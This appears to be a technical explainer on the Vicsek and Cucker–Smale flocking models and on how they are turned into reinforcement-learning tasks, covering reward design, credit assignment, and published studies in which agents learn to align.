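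The outcomes differ because turning other agents slows the opposing group in the Cucker–Smale model but not in the Vicsek model. Cucker–Smale agents influence each other equally, so when the ten change the combined velocity of the rest, their own changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. A Vicsek agent that turns round keeps its full speed and can help turn the next one, so a few agents can start a chain that reverses millions.

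"Stable" also means different things in the two models. The Cucker–Smale theorem guarantees that velocity differences decay after a push, but not that the flock returns to its old course. A Vicsek flock is stable if it stays ordered under continual noise, and the evidence for this comes mostly from simulations of limited length. If a Vicsek flock reverses and then becomes ordered again, it has recovered by the Cucker–Smale standard, because its members again share a direction. Physicists still count the reversal as a sign of metastability, because order may not return in a large enough system.

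### Groups of tens to thousands of agents

None of these experiments used groups of only a few hundred agents. Three hundred agents at a density of 2 fill a square only about as wide as the 20,000-agent droplet that Codina and colleagues placed in their flock. Even the smallest droplets of Karmakar and colleagues had about 1,600 agents. A group of a few hundred is too small to contain such a droplet and a surrounding flock.

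Spontaneous break-up should also be much rarer in small groups. Suppose a two-direction flock of a million agents breaks up once every 10,000 steps on average. If the 1/L² rule still held at small sizes, a flock of 1,000 at the same density would break up once every 10 million steps. A system smaller than the droplet needed to trigger this kind of break-up may never break up this way. The metastability of an infinite flock is therefore no reason to expect a flock of 1,000 to fall apart, and we can't infer from a small flock staying ordered that a large one would too.

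A small group can still change direction when some agents oppose the rest, but this depends more on local majorities than on the growth of a front. If ten Vicsek agents are all within range of each other, with seven heading east and three heading west, then without noise all ten head east after one step. If the three instead stay together and meet the other seven one at a time, they can turn each one west.

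Noise alone can also make a small flock reverse direction. If a small flock reverses after opposing agents join it, only a comparison with runs without those agents can show whether the agents caused the reversal.

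## How is a flocking model turned into a learning task?

To turn a flocking model into a learning task, a designer removes all or part of the alignment rule and lets a learning algorithm find a replacement. The designer also decides what each agent observes, what it can do, what earns a reward, and how long each episode (one run of the simulation from a fresh start) lasts. These choices need care because agents can often earn the full reward for alignment while ignoring each other.

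### A task built from the Vicsek model

Take 100 agents in a periodic square with sides of 5, an interaction radius of 1 and a speed of 0.03. Each episode starts with random positions and headings. At every step, agent i observes a single number, o_i, which is the angle from its own heading to the average heading of all agents in range, itself included. It then chooses a turn u_i of at most 10° to either side, and all agents update together:

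x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + v_i(t)

θ_i(t+1) = θ_i(t) + u_i + Δθ_i

The random turn Δθ_i is the same as in the original model. After the step, every agent receives the new polar order Φ as a shared reward. The episode ends after 1,000 steps, enough for an agent to fly six times the width of the square.

If agents could turn by any angle, Vicsek's rule would be the policy u_i = o_i. With the limit, the nearest equivalent is to turn towards the average by up to 10°. The three agents with headings of 0°, 30° and 90° from the earlier example observe 38.8°, 8.8° and −51.2°. Without noise, this policy turns them to 10°, 38.8° and 80°, and Φ rises from 0.80 to 0.88. The learner is not given this policy and has to find a good one from the rewards.

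*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Swarm Systems* (2016) uses nearly the same observation in a Vicsek task. *Learning to flock through reinforcement* (2019) also has agents observe a relative angle and act by turning, though its reward does not include alignment. A single angle is easy to learn from, but it leaves out how many neighbours an agent has and how closely their headings agree.

The discount factor matters as much as the episode length. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts 37% as much as an immediate one, and an agent flies 3 units in that time. Two groups on nearly parallel courses may take more than 100 steps to meet, so bringing them together adds little to the discounted reward. Raising γ to 0.999 extends the horizon tenfold, but each estimate of future reward then depends on many more random events.

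### Acceleration as the action

In a task built from the Cucker–Smale model with time steps of length h, each agent chooses an acceleration a_i, which replaces the sum over the other agents:

v_i(t+h) = v_i(t) + h a_i(t)

An agent might observe its neighbours' positions and velocities relative to its own, and receive the negative of the velocity variance, −Var, as its reward at each of 200 steps. The Cucker–Smale rule is again one possible policy, provided agents can see the whole group.

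If every agent could see all the others and accelerate without limit, setting a_i = (v̄ − v_i)/h, where v̄ is the average velocity and h is the time step, would give them all the average velocity in one step. *Graphs, Convolutions, and Neural Networks* (2020) contrasts this easy centralized solution with solutions that use only local information, which are "famously difficult to find". *Learning Decentralized Controllers for Robot Swarms with Graph Neural Networks* (2019) uses the variance in velocities as the quantity to minimize and caps accelerations at 100 m/s².

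An agent's number of neighbours changes over time, but an ordinary neural network needs an input of fixed length. Designers therefore average over the neighbours, keep only a fixed number of the nearest ones, or use a graph neural network, which can combine messages from any number of neighbours.

### Replacing the rule or tuning it

In both of these tasks, a policy replaces the alignment rule. Many published tasks keep the rule and have the learner adjust settings such as radii or the weight given to alignment. *Optimizing collective fieldtaxis of swarming agents through reinforcement learning* (2017) tuned only two radii of a fixed swarming rule. In *Learning to flock in open space by avoiding collisions and staying together*, Brambati, Celani and colleagues (2025) let agents learn how to weigh alignment against attraction in a Vicsek-like rule. In *EvoFlock*, Reynolds (2026) tuned 15 parameters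 of a hand-written flocking rule, including the weight and range of alignment, with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly discards poor parameter sets and combines better ones.

A controller can also act on agents that already align with each other. *Learning Optimal Feedback Operators and their Polynomial Approximation* (2022) adds a control term to each agent's Cucker–Smale equation, and *Harnessing swarms for directed migration of interacting active particles* (2025) applies one control to a whole swarm of aligning agents.

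When the learning task keeps the model's alignment rule, a flock is not evidence that the learner has discovered alignment. If all agents influence each other and β is at most 1/2, a flock forms even if the controller does nothing. The learner should therefore be judged by how much the controller adds. In the 2022 task, ten agents had a coupling of only K = 0.1 and ran for 3 time units, so the rule alone could have reduced velocity differences by at most 26%, and nearly all the agreement had to come from the controller.

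### Four rewards for alignment

The most direct reward is Φ for the whole group. A local alternative is neighbour agreement, the average cosine of the angles between an agent's heading and those of its n_i neighbours:

A_i = (1/n_i) Σ_j cos(θ_j − θ_i)

*Development of swarm behavior in artificial learning agents* (2020) likewise measures alignment globally, and also among neighbours because an agent perceives only its surroundings. If all N agents are in range of each other, the average of A_i is (NΦ² − 1)/(N − 1), so the global and local rewards rank group states in the same order. The rankings can differ only when some agents are out of range.

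The other two rewards are the negative velocity variance at each step, −Var(t), and the fall in variance during the step, Var(t) − Var(t+1). *Flocking Time and Graph Volume in Nonlinear Cucker–Smale Models with Dynamic Networks* (Song and Park, 2026) uses the fall in variance, plus a bonus for success and a penalty for missing a deadline. *Learning Decentralized Partially Observable Mean Field Control for Artificial Collective Behavior* (2023) rewards alignment in a Vicsek task and subtracts a penalty for the agents' actions.

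The table compares the four for ten agents of speed 1. In the middle case, two groups of five fly in opposite directions, out of range of each other. In the last case, one agent has just turned from west to east but is still among its old neighbours.

| Reward | All ten east | Five east, five west | One agent turns from west to east |
|---|---|---|---|
| Φ | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A_i, averaged over agents | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
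| −Var | 0 | −1 | −0.96 |
| Fall in variance | 0 | 0 | 0.04, once |

When all agents move at the same speed, −Var depends only on Φ, but not linearly. Raising Φ from 0 to 0.2 increases −Var by 0.04, while raising Φ from 0.8 to 1 increases −Var by 0.36. A disordered group therefore receives little reward when it first begins to align.

### Does the reward favour speed?

Over an episode of T steps, the falls in variance add up to

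[Var(0) − Var(1)] + [Var(1) − Var(2)] + … + [Var(T−1) − Var(T)] = Var(0) − Var(T)

Without discounting or a deadline, rewarding the fall in variance at each step gives agents no incentive to align sooner, because the intermediate values cancel in the total. If the variance starts at 1, a group that aligns perfectly in the first step collects a total of 1, and so does a group whose variance stays at 1 until it aligns perfectly in the hundredth. With −Var after each step as the reward, the first group collects 0 and the second −99.

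*Wide and Deep Graph Neural Network with Distributed Online Learning* (2021) reports a final velocity variance of 0.0035 for an optimal controller and 0.0065 for a learned one. If both started from the same variance, rewarding the fall in variance would give them total rewards only 0.003 apart. But the total variance over the run was 52 for the optimal controller and 79 for the learned one, so the robots took longer to match velocities under the learned controller.

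Discounting restores the incentive. With γ = 0.99, a fall of 1 in the hundredth step counts only 0.37. Over an endless episode, the discounted falls add up to

Var(0) − (1 − γ)[Var(1) + γVar(2) + γ²Var(3) + …]

The bracketed term is the discounted sum of the variances. Var(0) does not depend on the policy, so policies rank in the same order whether they are scored by the fall in variance or by −Var.

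A closely related formula again removes the incentive to align. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied rewards that can be added to a task without changing which policy is best. They define a potential P, which assigns a number to each state, and add γP(new state) − P(old state) to the reward at every step. If P = −Var, the added reward is Var(t) − γVar(t+1). Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, prove a formula for the discounted sum of such rewards, which here is Var(0) − γ^T Var(T). With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, a group that ends with a variance of 1 receives only 0.00004 less than one that ends perfectly aligned. This small difference is harmless when the formula supplements another reward, but when it is the only reward, almost every policy is equally good.

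Rewarding only improvements is worse still. If agents receive a reward equal to any fall in variance and no penalty when it rises, a group can scatter until Var = 0.5, realign, and collect 0.5 each time it repeats the cycle. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried this kind of bonus with agents that had to reach a goal on a grid, and none learned the task in 20 runs.

### Two groups that never meet

The two groups of five in the table have perfect neighbour agreement, and the reward discourages an agent from turning to match the other group. If an agent surrounded by four others flying west turns east, its A_i drops from 1 to −1, although Φ for all ten agents rises from 0 to 0.2.

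Vicsek and colleagues saw such splits when they simulated 300 agents with little noise in a square with sides of 25. The agents formed coherent groups that moved in different directions. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), agents that each seek as much influence as possible over their own future observations organise themselves into bands moving in opposite directions. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Decentralized Flocking Controllers with Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Network*, describe how earlier learned controllers could lose agreement between distant members and leave small clusters.

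Using Φ as the reward removes the false perfect score, but it requires measuring every heading during training, which is easy in a simulation and harder with robots. The agents also need a longer range, messages from farther away, or a leader. An agent in the western group sees four aligned neighbours, as it might in a perfect flock, so a policy that uses only this observation can't distinguish the two situations.

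### Agents with a compass

If each agent also observes its own compass heading, it can follow the policy "go east" and ignore everyone else. With turns of up to 10° per step and no noise, all agents face east after at most 18 steps. Φ and neighbour agreement are then 1, and the variance is zero, so none of the four rewards can distinguish this policy from real coordination.

With noise, agents that steer east by compass can even align better than agents that follow Vicsek's rule. If turns have no limit and η = 2, each compass agent faces east apart from its latest random turn, so a large group has a Φ of about 0.84. Vicsek agents cannot exceed that on average, because they are subject to the same noise and the local averages they follow also differ from place to place.

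The designer can remove the shortcut by showing agents only relative angles and letting them choose only turns relative to their own heading, as in the worked task. Rotating the whole map at the start of each episode does not help, because all agents would still share the same "east". With only relative angles, the flock cannot hold a course, so its heading wanders as in the Vicsek model. For drones that have compasses, the shortcut may be the better solution.

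The action space can also give agents a shared sense of direction. *Multi-Task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Skill Graphs* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes a flocking task in which robots have a top speed and choose a force along fixed x and y axes. If nothing blocked their way, the robots could all reach top speed in the same direction by constantly pushing east, without observing anything. Having them choose "forward" and "left" forces instead would prevent this, although a stationary robot has no forward direction unless its body has a front.

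### Aligned agents that drift apart

None of the four rewards depends on positions. Suppose Vicsek agents with η = 1 and a speed of 0.03 start at one point in open space. As long as they all stay in range, they share the same average heading and differ only in their latest random turns, so Φ stays around 0.96. But the turns also move them sideways, typically leaving two agents about 1.2 units apart sideways after 10,000 steps. That is more than the interaction radius, yet their reward has not changed.

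A reward for staying together can prevent this. *Sensor to Pixels* (2026), which trains robots to gather in one place, penalises an agent for each neighbour it loses and gives all agents a shared reward when the radius of the circle around the group shrinks. The agents must also be able to observe where their neighbours are. In the worked Vicsek task they see only an angle between headings, so they couldn't use a cohesion reward to learn to steer towards each other.

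Cohesion brings new problems because agents may collide or stop. A group at a standstill never disperses and has zero velocity variance. Reynolds found that when speed could vary, his search easily settled on not moving, so he added a target speed of 19 to 21 metres per second. In *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026), robots tended to stay in place when the penalty for stopping was too small. Each such addition needs a weight, and the result depends on the relative weights.

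### Who receives the reward?

With a shared reward, all agents receive the same number, so one agent's mistake lowers everyone's reward. If nine agents fly east and one flies north, Φ is 0.906, and all ten receive that reward. Working out which agent's action helped or harmed the group is called credit assignment.

As the group grows, it becomes harder for an agent to tell from Φ whether its own turn helped. Suppose 100 agents fly roughly the same way while each tries random turns of up to 29°. If an agent flying at right angles to the rest turns to join them, Φ rises by about 0.01, while the other agents' random turns make it vary by about 0.004. With 10,000 agents, the gain is 0.0001 and the variation 0.0004, so the agent needs about 100 times as many trials to recognise the benefit with the same confidence.

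Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, give an approximate formula for policy gradient methods, in which the variance of one agent's learning signal is

σ²_self + (N − 1)σ²_others

The first term comes from the agent's own exploration and the second from that of the other agents. If the two σ² are equal, the variance is 10 for ten agents and 1,000 for a thousand.

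Individual rewards such as A_i avoid most of this noise because they depend only on an agent and its neighbours. But they can make an agent's interest conflict with the group's, as they do for the agent that turns east alone.

A difference reward is a compromise that gives each agent the group's reward minus the reward the group would have had without that agent. In the example with nine agents flying east and one north, removing the agent flying north raises Φ from 0.906 to 1, so its difference reward is −0.094. Removing one of the other nine lowers Φ to 0.896, so each of them receives about +0.010.

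For a single value of Φ, this takes one extra calculation per agent. Including later consequences requires simulating what would have happened without the agent. *Counterfactual rewards promote collective transport using individually controlled swarm microrobots* (2024) did this for real microrobots, because under team rewards some agents can stay "lazy" and benefit from the others' work. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026), a measure of fire damage was 20.9% for agents trained with difference rewards, compared with 26.6% for agents trained with a shared reward. Agents trained with difference rewards also outperformed those with purely local rewards. Yang and Liu point out that the noise in a difference reward still grows with the number of agents.

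### Three published tasks

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation and Competition*, trained groups of 15 and 30 agents that fly at constant speed and choose among five turns. Each agent observes the positions and velocities of its nearest neighbours. The authors designed a reward for each of Reynolds's three rules and a penalty for entering obstacles, and they summed everything over the group. They left the alignment reward out of the experiments, because in trial runs it had little connection with performance. (The paper also prints it in two contradictory forms, one of which grows as headings differ more.)

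To deal with credit assignment, the training method combines the shared reward with a form of evolution. The program regularly ranks agents by the rewards they have collected over 20 steps, and some of the worst agents may copy the neural network of one of the best. An agent that has collected 60% of the best agents' average has a 40% chance of having its network replaced. With 30 agents, this method produced a visible flock with no agent inside an obstacle, whereas ordinary independent Q-learning left almost a third of the agents inside one. The reported results are total rewards and snapshots, which do not show how well the agents' headings agreed.

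Groups can be much larger if agents share one policy and receive individual rewards. Langham-Lopez, Schmon and Cannon (2022), in *High Performance Simulation for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded each agent for being close to others and penalised collisions. Each agent observes its own speed and the distance to the nearest object in each of 128 directions, then chooses an acceleration and a turn. Every agent's experience trains the same PPO policy, so 16,000 agents yield about 2 million observations in 128 simulation steps. Training with that many agents took around 3.5 minutes on one graphics processor. The paper aims to demonstrate speed and reports no measure of alignment. A single observation does not include neighbours' headings, so the agents could not apply Vicsek's rule directly.

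Zhu and colleagues used flocking as one of two skills for robots that also have to fight an opposing team. Their flocking reward has separate penalties for distances above a target, distances below it, and misalignment, measured as the gap between a robot's heading and the average of its neighbours' headings. The penalty is 1.5 for being 0.1 m too close to a neighbour and 2.8 for moving at right angles to perfectly aligned neighbours.

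In one study, researchers trained 50 simulated robots and made several of them leaders with fixed movements, because a swarm with limited sight might otherwise split. The robots settled at nearly equal distances, and with periodic boundaries they followed all three of Reynolds's rules well. But leaders that never adjust can impose a common velocity on a group, so the result does not show that the robots would agree on a velocity without leaders. A separate program chose when to flock and when to fight. The system also worked with six real robots in an area of 5 by 5 metres.

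### Why researchers choose flocking tasks

Flocking tasks have continuous actions, such as a turn or an acceleration, whereas many games offer only a few moves. The rules also stay the same whether there are ten agents or ten thousand, so researchers can test whether a policy trained in a small group still works in a large one.

Flocking is attractive as a learning task mainly because a good solution already exists. A learned policy can be compared with Vicsek's rule at the same noise and group size, or with a central controller that sees every agent. *Wide and Deep Graph Neural Network with Distributed Online Learning* reports an optimal total variance of 52, compared with 79 for the learned controller and 428 for a simpler linear one, so the task clearly separates good controllers from poor ones. For the Cucker–Smale model, the 2007 theorem guarantees flocking from every starting state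 when all agents see each other and β is below 1/2, so a learned policy that fails to flock from even one starting state under those conditions does worse than the original rule.

Neither the Vicsek rule nor the Cucker–Smale rule is necessarily the best possible, so a learned policy may outperform them. A high score is also weak evidence about why animals flock. *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging* (2026) objects that agents in such studies typically receive a reward for matching their neighbours' velocity, "so that flocking is built into the objective".

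## Do agents learn to align when alignment is not rewarded?

Agents can learn to align without being rewarded for matching headings if alignment helps them achieve another goal. Agents have learned to align while trying to keep their neighbours, avoid crowding, escape predators or reach distant food. Other goals produced clusters, disordered swarms or streams moving in opposite directions. The outcome also depends on what agents can observe and how they can move, and some designs leave them few alternatives to alignment.

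### Keeping one's neighbours

In *Learning to flock through reinforcement*, Mihir Durve, Fernando Peruani and Antonio Celani penalised agents for losing contact with others. Their agents move at a constant speed of 0.5 in a periodic square with a density of 2 and perceive others within a distance of 1, so an agent has about six neighbours on average. At each step, an agent receives a penalty of 1 if it has fewer neighbours than at the previous step, and 0 otherwise. The penalty is the same for losing five neighbours as for losing one, and an agent that loses one neighbour but gains another is not penalised.

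An agent observes only the angle between its own heading and the average heading of its neighbours. In the coarsest version, the angle falls into one of 32 bins, each 11.25° wide, and the agent picks one of seven turns, up to 33.75° to either side. Its Q-table therefore has 224 cells. After each step, the agent updates the cell it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[c − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the observed angle, a is the turn, c is the cost that followed, and α is the learning rate, 0.005. Over many visits, the cell's value approaches the average cost of making that turn at that angle. The agent usually picks the turn with the lowest estimate and sometimes a random one. All cells start at zero, so an untried turn has an estimated cost of zero and the agent soon tries it.

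In the first experiment, a single learner joined an ordered flock of 200 agents that followed a fixed version of Vicsek's rule, turning towards the average heading by at most 33.75° per step. At first the learner lost neighbours at about half of all steps, and training reduced this to about one step in ten. After training, the learner's preferred turn at each angle matched the fixed rule, although it had received no reward for imitating the others.

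The second experiment is more informative, because a newcomer to an aligned flock has an obvious reason to align. Durve and colleagues removed the fixed-rule agents and let every agent learn separately, starting from a table of zeros. After a few hundred episodes, the loss rate settled at a low value that hardly depended on group size. With 128 angle bins and 28 possible turns, agents kept their neighbours in about 97% of steps. The average learned rule again matched Vicsek's, and polar order rose as the loss rate fell. In a group of 100, every agent learned to fly straight on when already aligned, with an estimated penalty of about 0.1, clearly below that of any turn.

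Two agents whose headings differ by an angle δ change their relative position by 2 × 0.5 × sin(δ/2) per step. At 90° this is 0.71 units, so they can lose each other within a step or two. At 11.25°, the width of a coarse bin, it is 0.1 units, and they need about ten steps to drift one interaction radius. At 2.8°, the width of the finest bins, they need about 40 steps, which is probably why finer bins reduced the losses.

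### Is alignment the best way to stay together?

Durve and colleagues conclude that alignment is an optimal strategy for cohesion when agents perceive only the velocities of their neighbours. This condition matters because an agent that observes only a relative heading cannot steer towards its neighbours or slow down to wait for them, so matching their heading is almost the only useful thing it can do.

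Unlike ordinary Q-learning, the update rule also has no term for later costs, which amounts to a discount factor γ of 0. A turn that loses one neighbour now but prevents five losses later would therefore look like a bad choice. Parallel flight keeps neighbours both now and later, so the omission may not change the result, but the experiment does not test this.

Rules other than Vicsek's would also work for the whole group. Suppose every agent turned to the average heading and then another 11.25° to the left. Once aligned, all agents would fly identical circles with a radius of about 2.5 units, so the distances between them would stay constant and none would be penalised. A single agent that flew straight on would lose its neighbours, so no agent could gain by being the only one to abandon the rule. The experiment shows that separate learners can find one rule that suits everyone, but not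 that this rule is better than all others.

An agent can also avoid the penalty by having no neighbours to lose. In open space, an agent that left the group would incur no penalty from then on. In the periodic square, it soon meets others again, so leaving is of little use.

Borra, Cencini and Celani (2021), in *Optimal collision avoidance in swarms of active Brownian particles*, calculated the best policy instead of training agents to find it. Their agents also fly at constant speed, while noise keeps turning them off course. They pay for collisions, which cost more the more their headings differ, and they pay for steering. To make the problem solvable, Borra and colleagues assumed that agents are spread evenly and respond only to the average heading of the whole group. The solution then depends on a single number:

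h = ρg/(kD²)

Here ρ is the density, g measures how strongly the cost of a collision depends on the difference in heading, k is the cost of steering, and D is the noise strength. If the group has a weak polar order Φ, its members' best response produces an order of about hΦ/2, so order grows only if h is above 2. If h is 6 and the noise doubles, h falls to 1.5, and the best policy is not to steer.

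For h above 2, the best policy is close to turning towards the average heading at a rate proportional to the sine of the angle, much as in the continuous-time Vicsek model. The match becomes exact when collisions are penalized far more heavily than steering. This supports the claim of optimality, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. In an evenly spread group, agents can't reduce the number of collisions and can only make them milder by flying in parallel. The part of the collision penalty that doesn't depend on heading does not affect the solution, so the problem has the same solution as one that rewards alignment directly.

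### Staying close without crowding

Brambati, Celani and colleagues moved the problem to open space, where a group that only aligns eventually disperses. Each agent responds to its Voronoi neighbours. Every point of the plane belongs to the region of the nearest agent, and two agents are neighbours if their regions share a border. An agent that strays therefore still has neighbours, however far away.

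At each step, an agent's new heading is the direction of

(1 − w)A + wC + noise

A is a unit vector along the neighbours' average heading, C is a unit vector towards the centre of their positions, and the noise is a random vector of length 0.3. The agent only aligns when w = 0 and only steers towards its neighbours when w = 1. It observes its mean distance d to its neighbours and chooses w from 11 values between 0 and 1.

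The cost comes from the function

L(d) = a/d − b/√d

with a = 1 and b = 2. It is lowest at a distance of 1, where L = −1. At a distance of 4 it is −0.75, and at 0.1 it is 3.7, so crowding is far more costly than moderate separation. An agent pays the increase in L from one step to the next, or earns the decrease. As in the 2019 experiments, its Q-table estimates only the next step's cost.

Groups of 100 agents learned to flock with a polar order of about 0.95 and a mean distance from the centre of about 2. When a neighbour was closer than about 2, agents chose almost pure alignment. At larger distances they mixed alignment with attraction, in proportions that differed between training runs. The flock still held together when Brambati and colleagues replaced these proportions with random ones, so the exact mixture matters little at larger distances.

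The one exception was at distances below 0.2, where agents preferred attraction even though they were already too close. An agent travels 0.2 units per step, so two agents this close that head for each other can pass each other and end up farther apart. At a speed of 0.05, agents in this range mostly aligned too.

To test whether the crowding penalty was necessary, Brambati and colleagues replaced L(d) with L(d + 1), which is lowest at a distance of zero. Agents then learned to head for their neighbours almost all the time, and they formed a compact swarm without a common direction. Smaller shifts, up to about 0.6, still led to a flock. At a shift of 0.6, the preferred distance is 0.4 and L is only about 0.08 higher at zero distance, so a mild crowding penalty was enough to produce flocking.

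Brambati and colleagues suggest that some animals may flock instead of swarming because they need to avoid collisions as well as stay together. The result fits that idea, but alignment was one of only two behaviours the agents were given. Apart from noise, an agent that is too close to its neighbours can only align with them, approach them or combine the two, so it has to align to avoid approaching further. Agents that could also turn away might have solved the same problem without moving in a common direction.

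Reynolds found something similar with his evolutionary search. It scored flocks for speed, obstacle avoidance and spacing. Spacing was ideal when an agent's nearest neighbour was two to four body diameters away. The search did not score alignment, and Reynolds had not known whether he would need to add a score for it, but the best flocks still flew on nearly parallel paths. Here too, the rule he tuned already included alignment. The parameters also depended on the cramped surroundings in which he tuned them, and in open space small groups flew off in different directions.

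### One shared table or many separate ones

Brambati and colleagues tested agents that either updated one shared Q-table or each kept their own. With 100 agents, both methods led to the same kind of flock, though separate learning took more episodes. With 1,600 agents, polar order was still about 0.94 with shared learning but only 0.84 with separate learning, where the group also partly lost its cohesion.

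Some agents that learned alone had still not learned a good policy by the end of training, because they had too little experience. The table has 220 cells, one for each combination of 20 distance bins and 11 values of w. When 1,600 agents share it, they make 1,600 updates per step, whereas an agent that learns alone makes one. Agents also spend most of their time close to their neighbours, so an agent that learns alone rarely practises what to do after straying.

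A few poor learners can account for the gap. If a tenth of the agents flew in random directions while the rest kept an order of 0.94, the order of the whole group would be about 0.85. Even fewer poor learners may be enough, since they also disturb their neighbours. Settings that kept agents exploring for longer improved cohesion in large groups. This suggests that separate learners fall behind because some have explored too little, not because individual and group interests conflict.

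### Escaping predators

Staying in a group is only a means to other ends, such as safety or food. Durve and colleagues left open whether agents would also learn to align if they were rewarded for those ends directly. In *Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors*, Li, Li and Zhao (2023) tested this with ten prey and three predators that learned at the same time in a periodic square. A prey agent received −1 while in contact with a predator, and the predator received +1. Both also received small penalties for accelerating and turning.

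Li and colleagues measured alignment between each agent and its nearest neighbour as half the length of the sum of their headings. The measure is 1 for parallel headings and averages 0.64 for random ones. Among the prey, alignment rose from 0.65 to about 0.82 over 2,000 episodes, including the start of each episode, before flocks had formed. In a test with 50 trained prey, it reached about 0.96, which corresponds to headings roughly 33° apart. The prey formed several flocks with different headings, so a measure of order for the whole group would have missed much of this alignment.

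Alignment stayed at the random level in prey trained without predators. Prey trained with predators still aligned after Li and colleagues removed the predators, so they were not merely fleeing in the same direction.

It is less certain that the prey aligned by responding to each other. They all shared one policy, and each observed its own position and heading. If the policy learned to steer in a certain direction in each part of the square, nearby prey would head the same way even if they ignored each other. Reducing the range of sight to a third of the largest possible distance lowered the alignment measure from 0.82 to 0.75. This suggests that seeing each other mattered, though the shorter range also hid distant predators. Showing trained prey their neighbours with scrambled headings would distinguish between the two explanations.

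### Finding food

Agents searching for food can also learn to align, depending on how far away the food is. In *Development of swarm behavior in artificial learning agents*, Andrea López-Incera and colleagues trained 60 agents on a circular track with 500 positions. In each of 50 rounds, an agent either kept going or turned round, then moved one position. It could not see the food, but it could see other agents up to six positions ahead and behind. In each direction, it could tell whether there were at least three agents and whether most were approaching or receding. Every five rounds, noise gave each agent a random direction.

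When the food was 21 positions from the centre of the starting area, the agents learned to align. An agent moving with a dense swarm kept going 99% of the time, and one facing against it turned round 97% of the time. When the food was 4 positions away, the agents learned to move towards where there were more agents and formed compact groups with no common direction.

In the first case, alignment served as a kind of memory. A lone agent could do no better than fly straight between the random changes of direction. Its ten flights of five steps each typically took it 5√10 ≈ 16 positions from its start, and only about a third of such agents reached the distant food. In a swarm, an agent that noise had turned round could use its neighbours' directions to recover its course. Food lay in both directions, and in some trials the agents split into two well-aligned groups that went opposite ways.

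These agents, unlike those of Durve and colleagues, learned from delayed rewards. When an agent reached the food, its learning rule also credited the earlier choices that led there, with 20% less credit for each round further back. Alignment can therefore also emerge when its benefit comes many rounds later.

Six years later, in *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging*, Gorka Muñoz-Gil, López-Incera and colleagues studied foraging in two dimensions. In the main experiments, 50 agents searched a periodic square of side 50 for 100 targets that they could not see. An agent received a reward of 1 for each target it found, and for a while afterwards other agents could see that it had found one. Each agent saw within a 45° cone ahead of it and could distinguish only between no agent, an unsuccessful agent and a recently successful one. It could continue straight or turn in a random direction.

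Agents with a short visual range searched as if they were blind. When they could see far enough, they switched to turning at every step until a successful agent came into view, then flying straight in that direction. In one setting, the switch came at a visual range of 6. Agents' rate of finding targets jumped, and they began to cluster. This happened most easily when collected targets stayed available to other agents. When collecting a target made it temporarily unavailable to everyone, agents needed to see farther before following became worthwhile.

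The order in this experiment was in the agents' positions, not their headings. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues measured it with the Clark–Evans index, which is the mean distance to the nearest neighbour divided by the distance expected for random positions. For 25 agents in this square, the expected distance is about 5 units, so an index of 0.5 would mean a mean distance of about 2.5. The index was about 1 for agents that searched alone and clearly below 1 after the switch. The agents could not have followed Vicsek's rule, because they did not observe the headings of others and could not choose which way to turn.

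The study is therefore evidence that a reward for food can bring agents together, but not that it makes them align. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues also mistakenly describe *Learning to flock through reinforcement* as rewarding agents for matching velocities. Its agents were penalized only for losing neighbours.

### Keeping options open

Some researchers give agents no external goal and let them seek influence over their own future. One measure of this is empowerment, which describes how much an agent's possible actions can affect what it will later observe. For a single action and a single observed quantity, with normally distributed noise, it is

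E = ½ ln(1 + signal/noise)

The signal is the variance that the agent's own actions can cause in the observed quantity, and the noise is the variance from all other sources, including other agents' actions. E is 0.69 when the signal is three times the noise and 0.20 when it is half the noise.

In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Tristan Shah and colleagues applied empowerment to 125 agents in a periodic square. The agents already followed a Vicsek-type alignment rule, but each could also steer and observed its own future heading. The agents were not trained. Instead, a program calculated at every step which action would increase each agent's empowerment. Without the extra steering, polar order approached 1 and empowerment fell, whereas with it, order stayed near zero and the agents formed two streams moving in opposite directions.

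A likely explanation is that aligned neighbours undo an agent's turns. Suppose the built-in pull on an agent's heading is proportional to the sine of the angle between its heading and a neighbour's. The pull then reverses a small turn if the two fly in nearly the same direction, and enlarges it if they fly in opposite directions. With equal numbers of neighbours flying each way, the pulls cancel and the turn lasts. An agent therefore has more control over its heading when some neighbours fly the opposite way.

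A second simulation fits this explanation. Shah and colleagues had 99 agents act to increase the empowerment of one chosen agent instead of their own. The 99 aligned with each other, and the chosen agent flew against them.

Charlesworth and Turner (2019), in *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, had earlier obtained an ordinary flock from a similar principle, future-state maximisation. Each agent chooses the move that gives it access to the largest number of different future views. The 50 agents are discs of radius 1 in open space. Each has 40 visual sensors covering 9° each, and a sensor switches on if other discs fill more than half of it. At each step an agent can fly straight at a speed of 8, 10 or 12, or turn 15° left or right at a speed of 10.

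Before moving, the agent works through all sequences of four moves, assuming that the others will fly straight on at a speed of 10. For each possible first move, it counts the different sensor patterns it could encounter, and it picks the move with the highest count. A sequence ends if it leads to a collision, so collisions reduce the count. The resulting flocks had a polar order of about 0.98 and stayed together, with collisions typically 100 to 1,000 times rarer than in a control.

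Alignment helps because it keeps agents in sight of each other. A single disc more than about 25 units away is too small to switch on a sensor. Two agents flying in opposite directions separate by 20 units per step, so they soon lose sight of each other, and an empty view counts only once however often it occurs. An aligned agent can speed up or slow down for four steps to move 8 units forwards or backwards relative to its neighbours, and so see them from many different angles.

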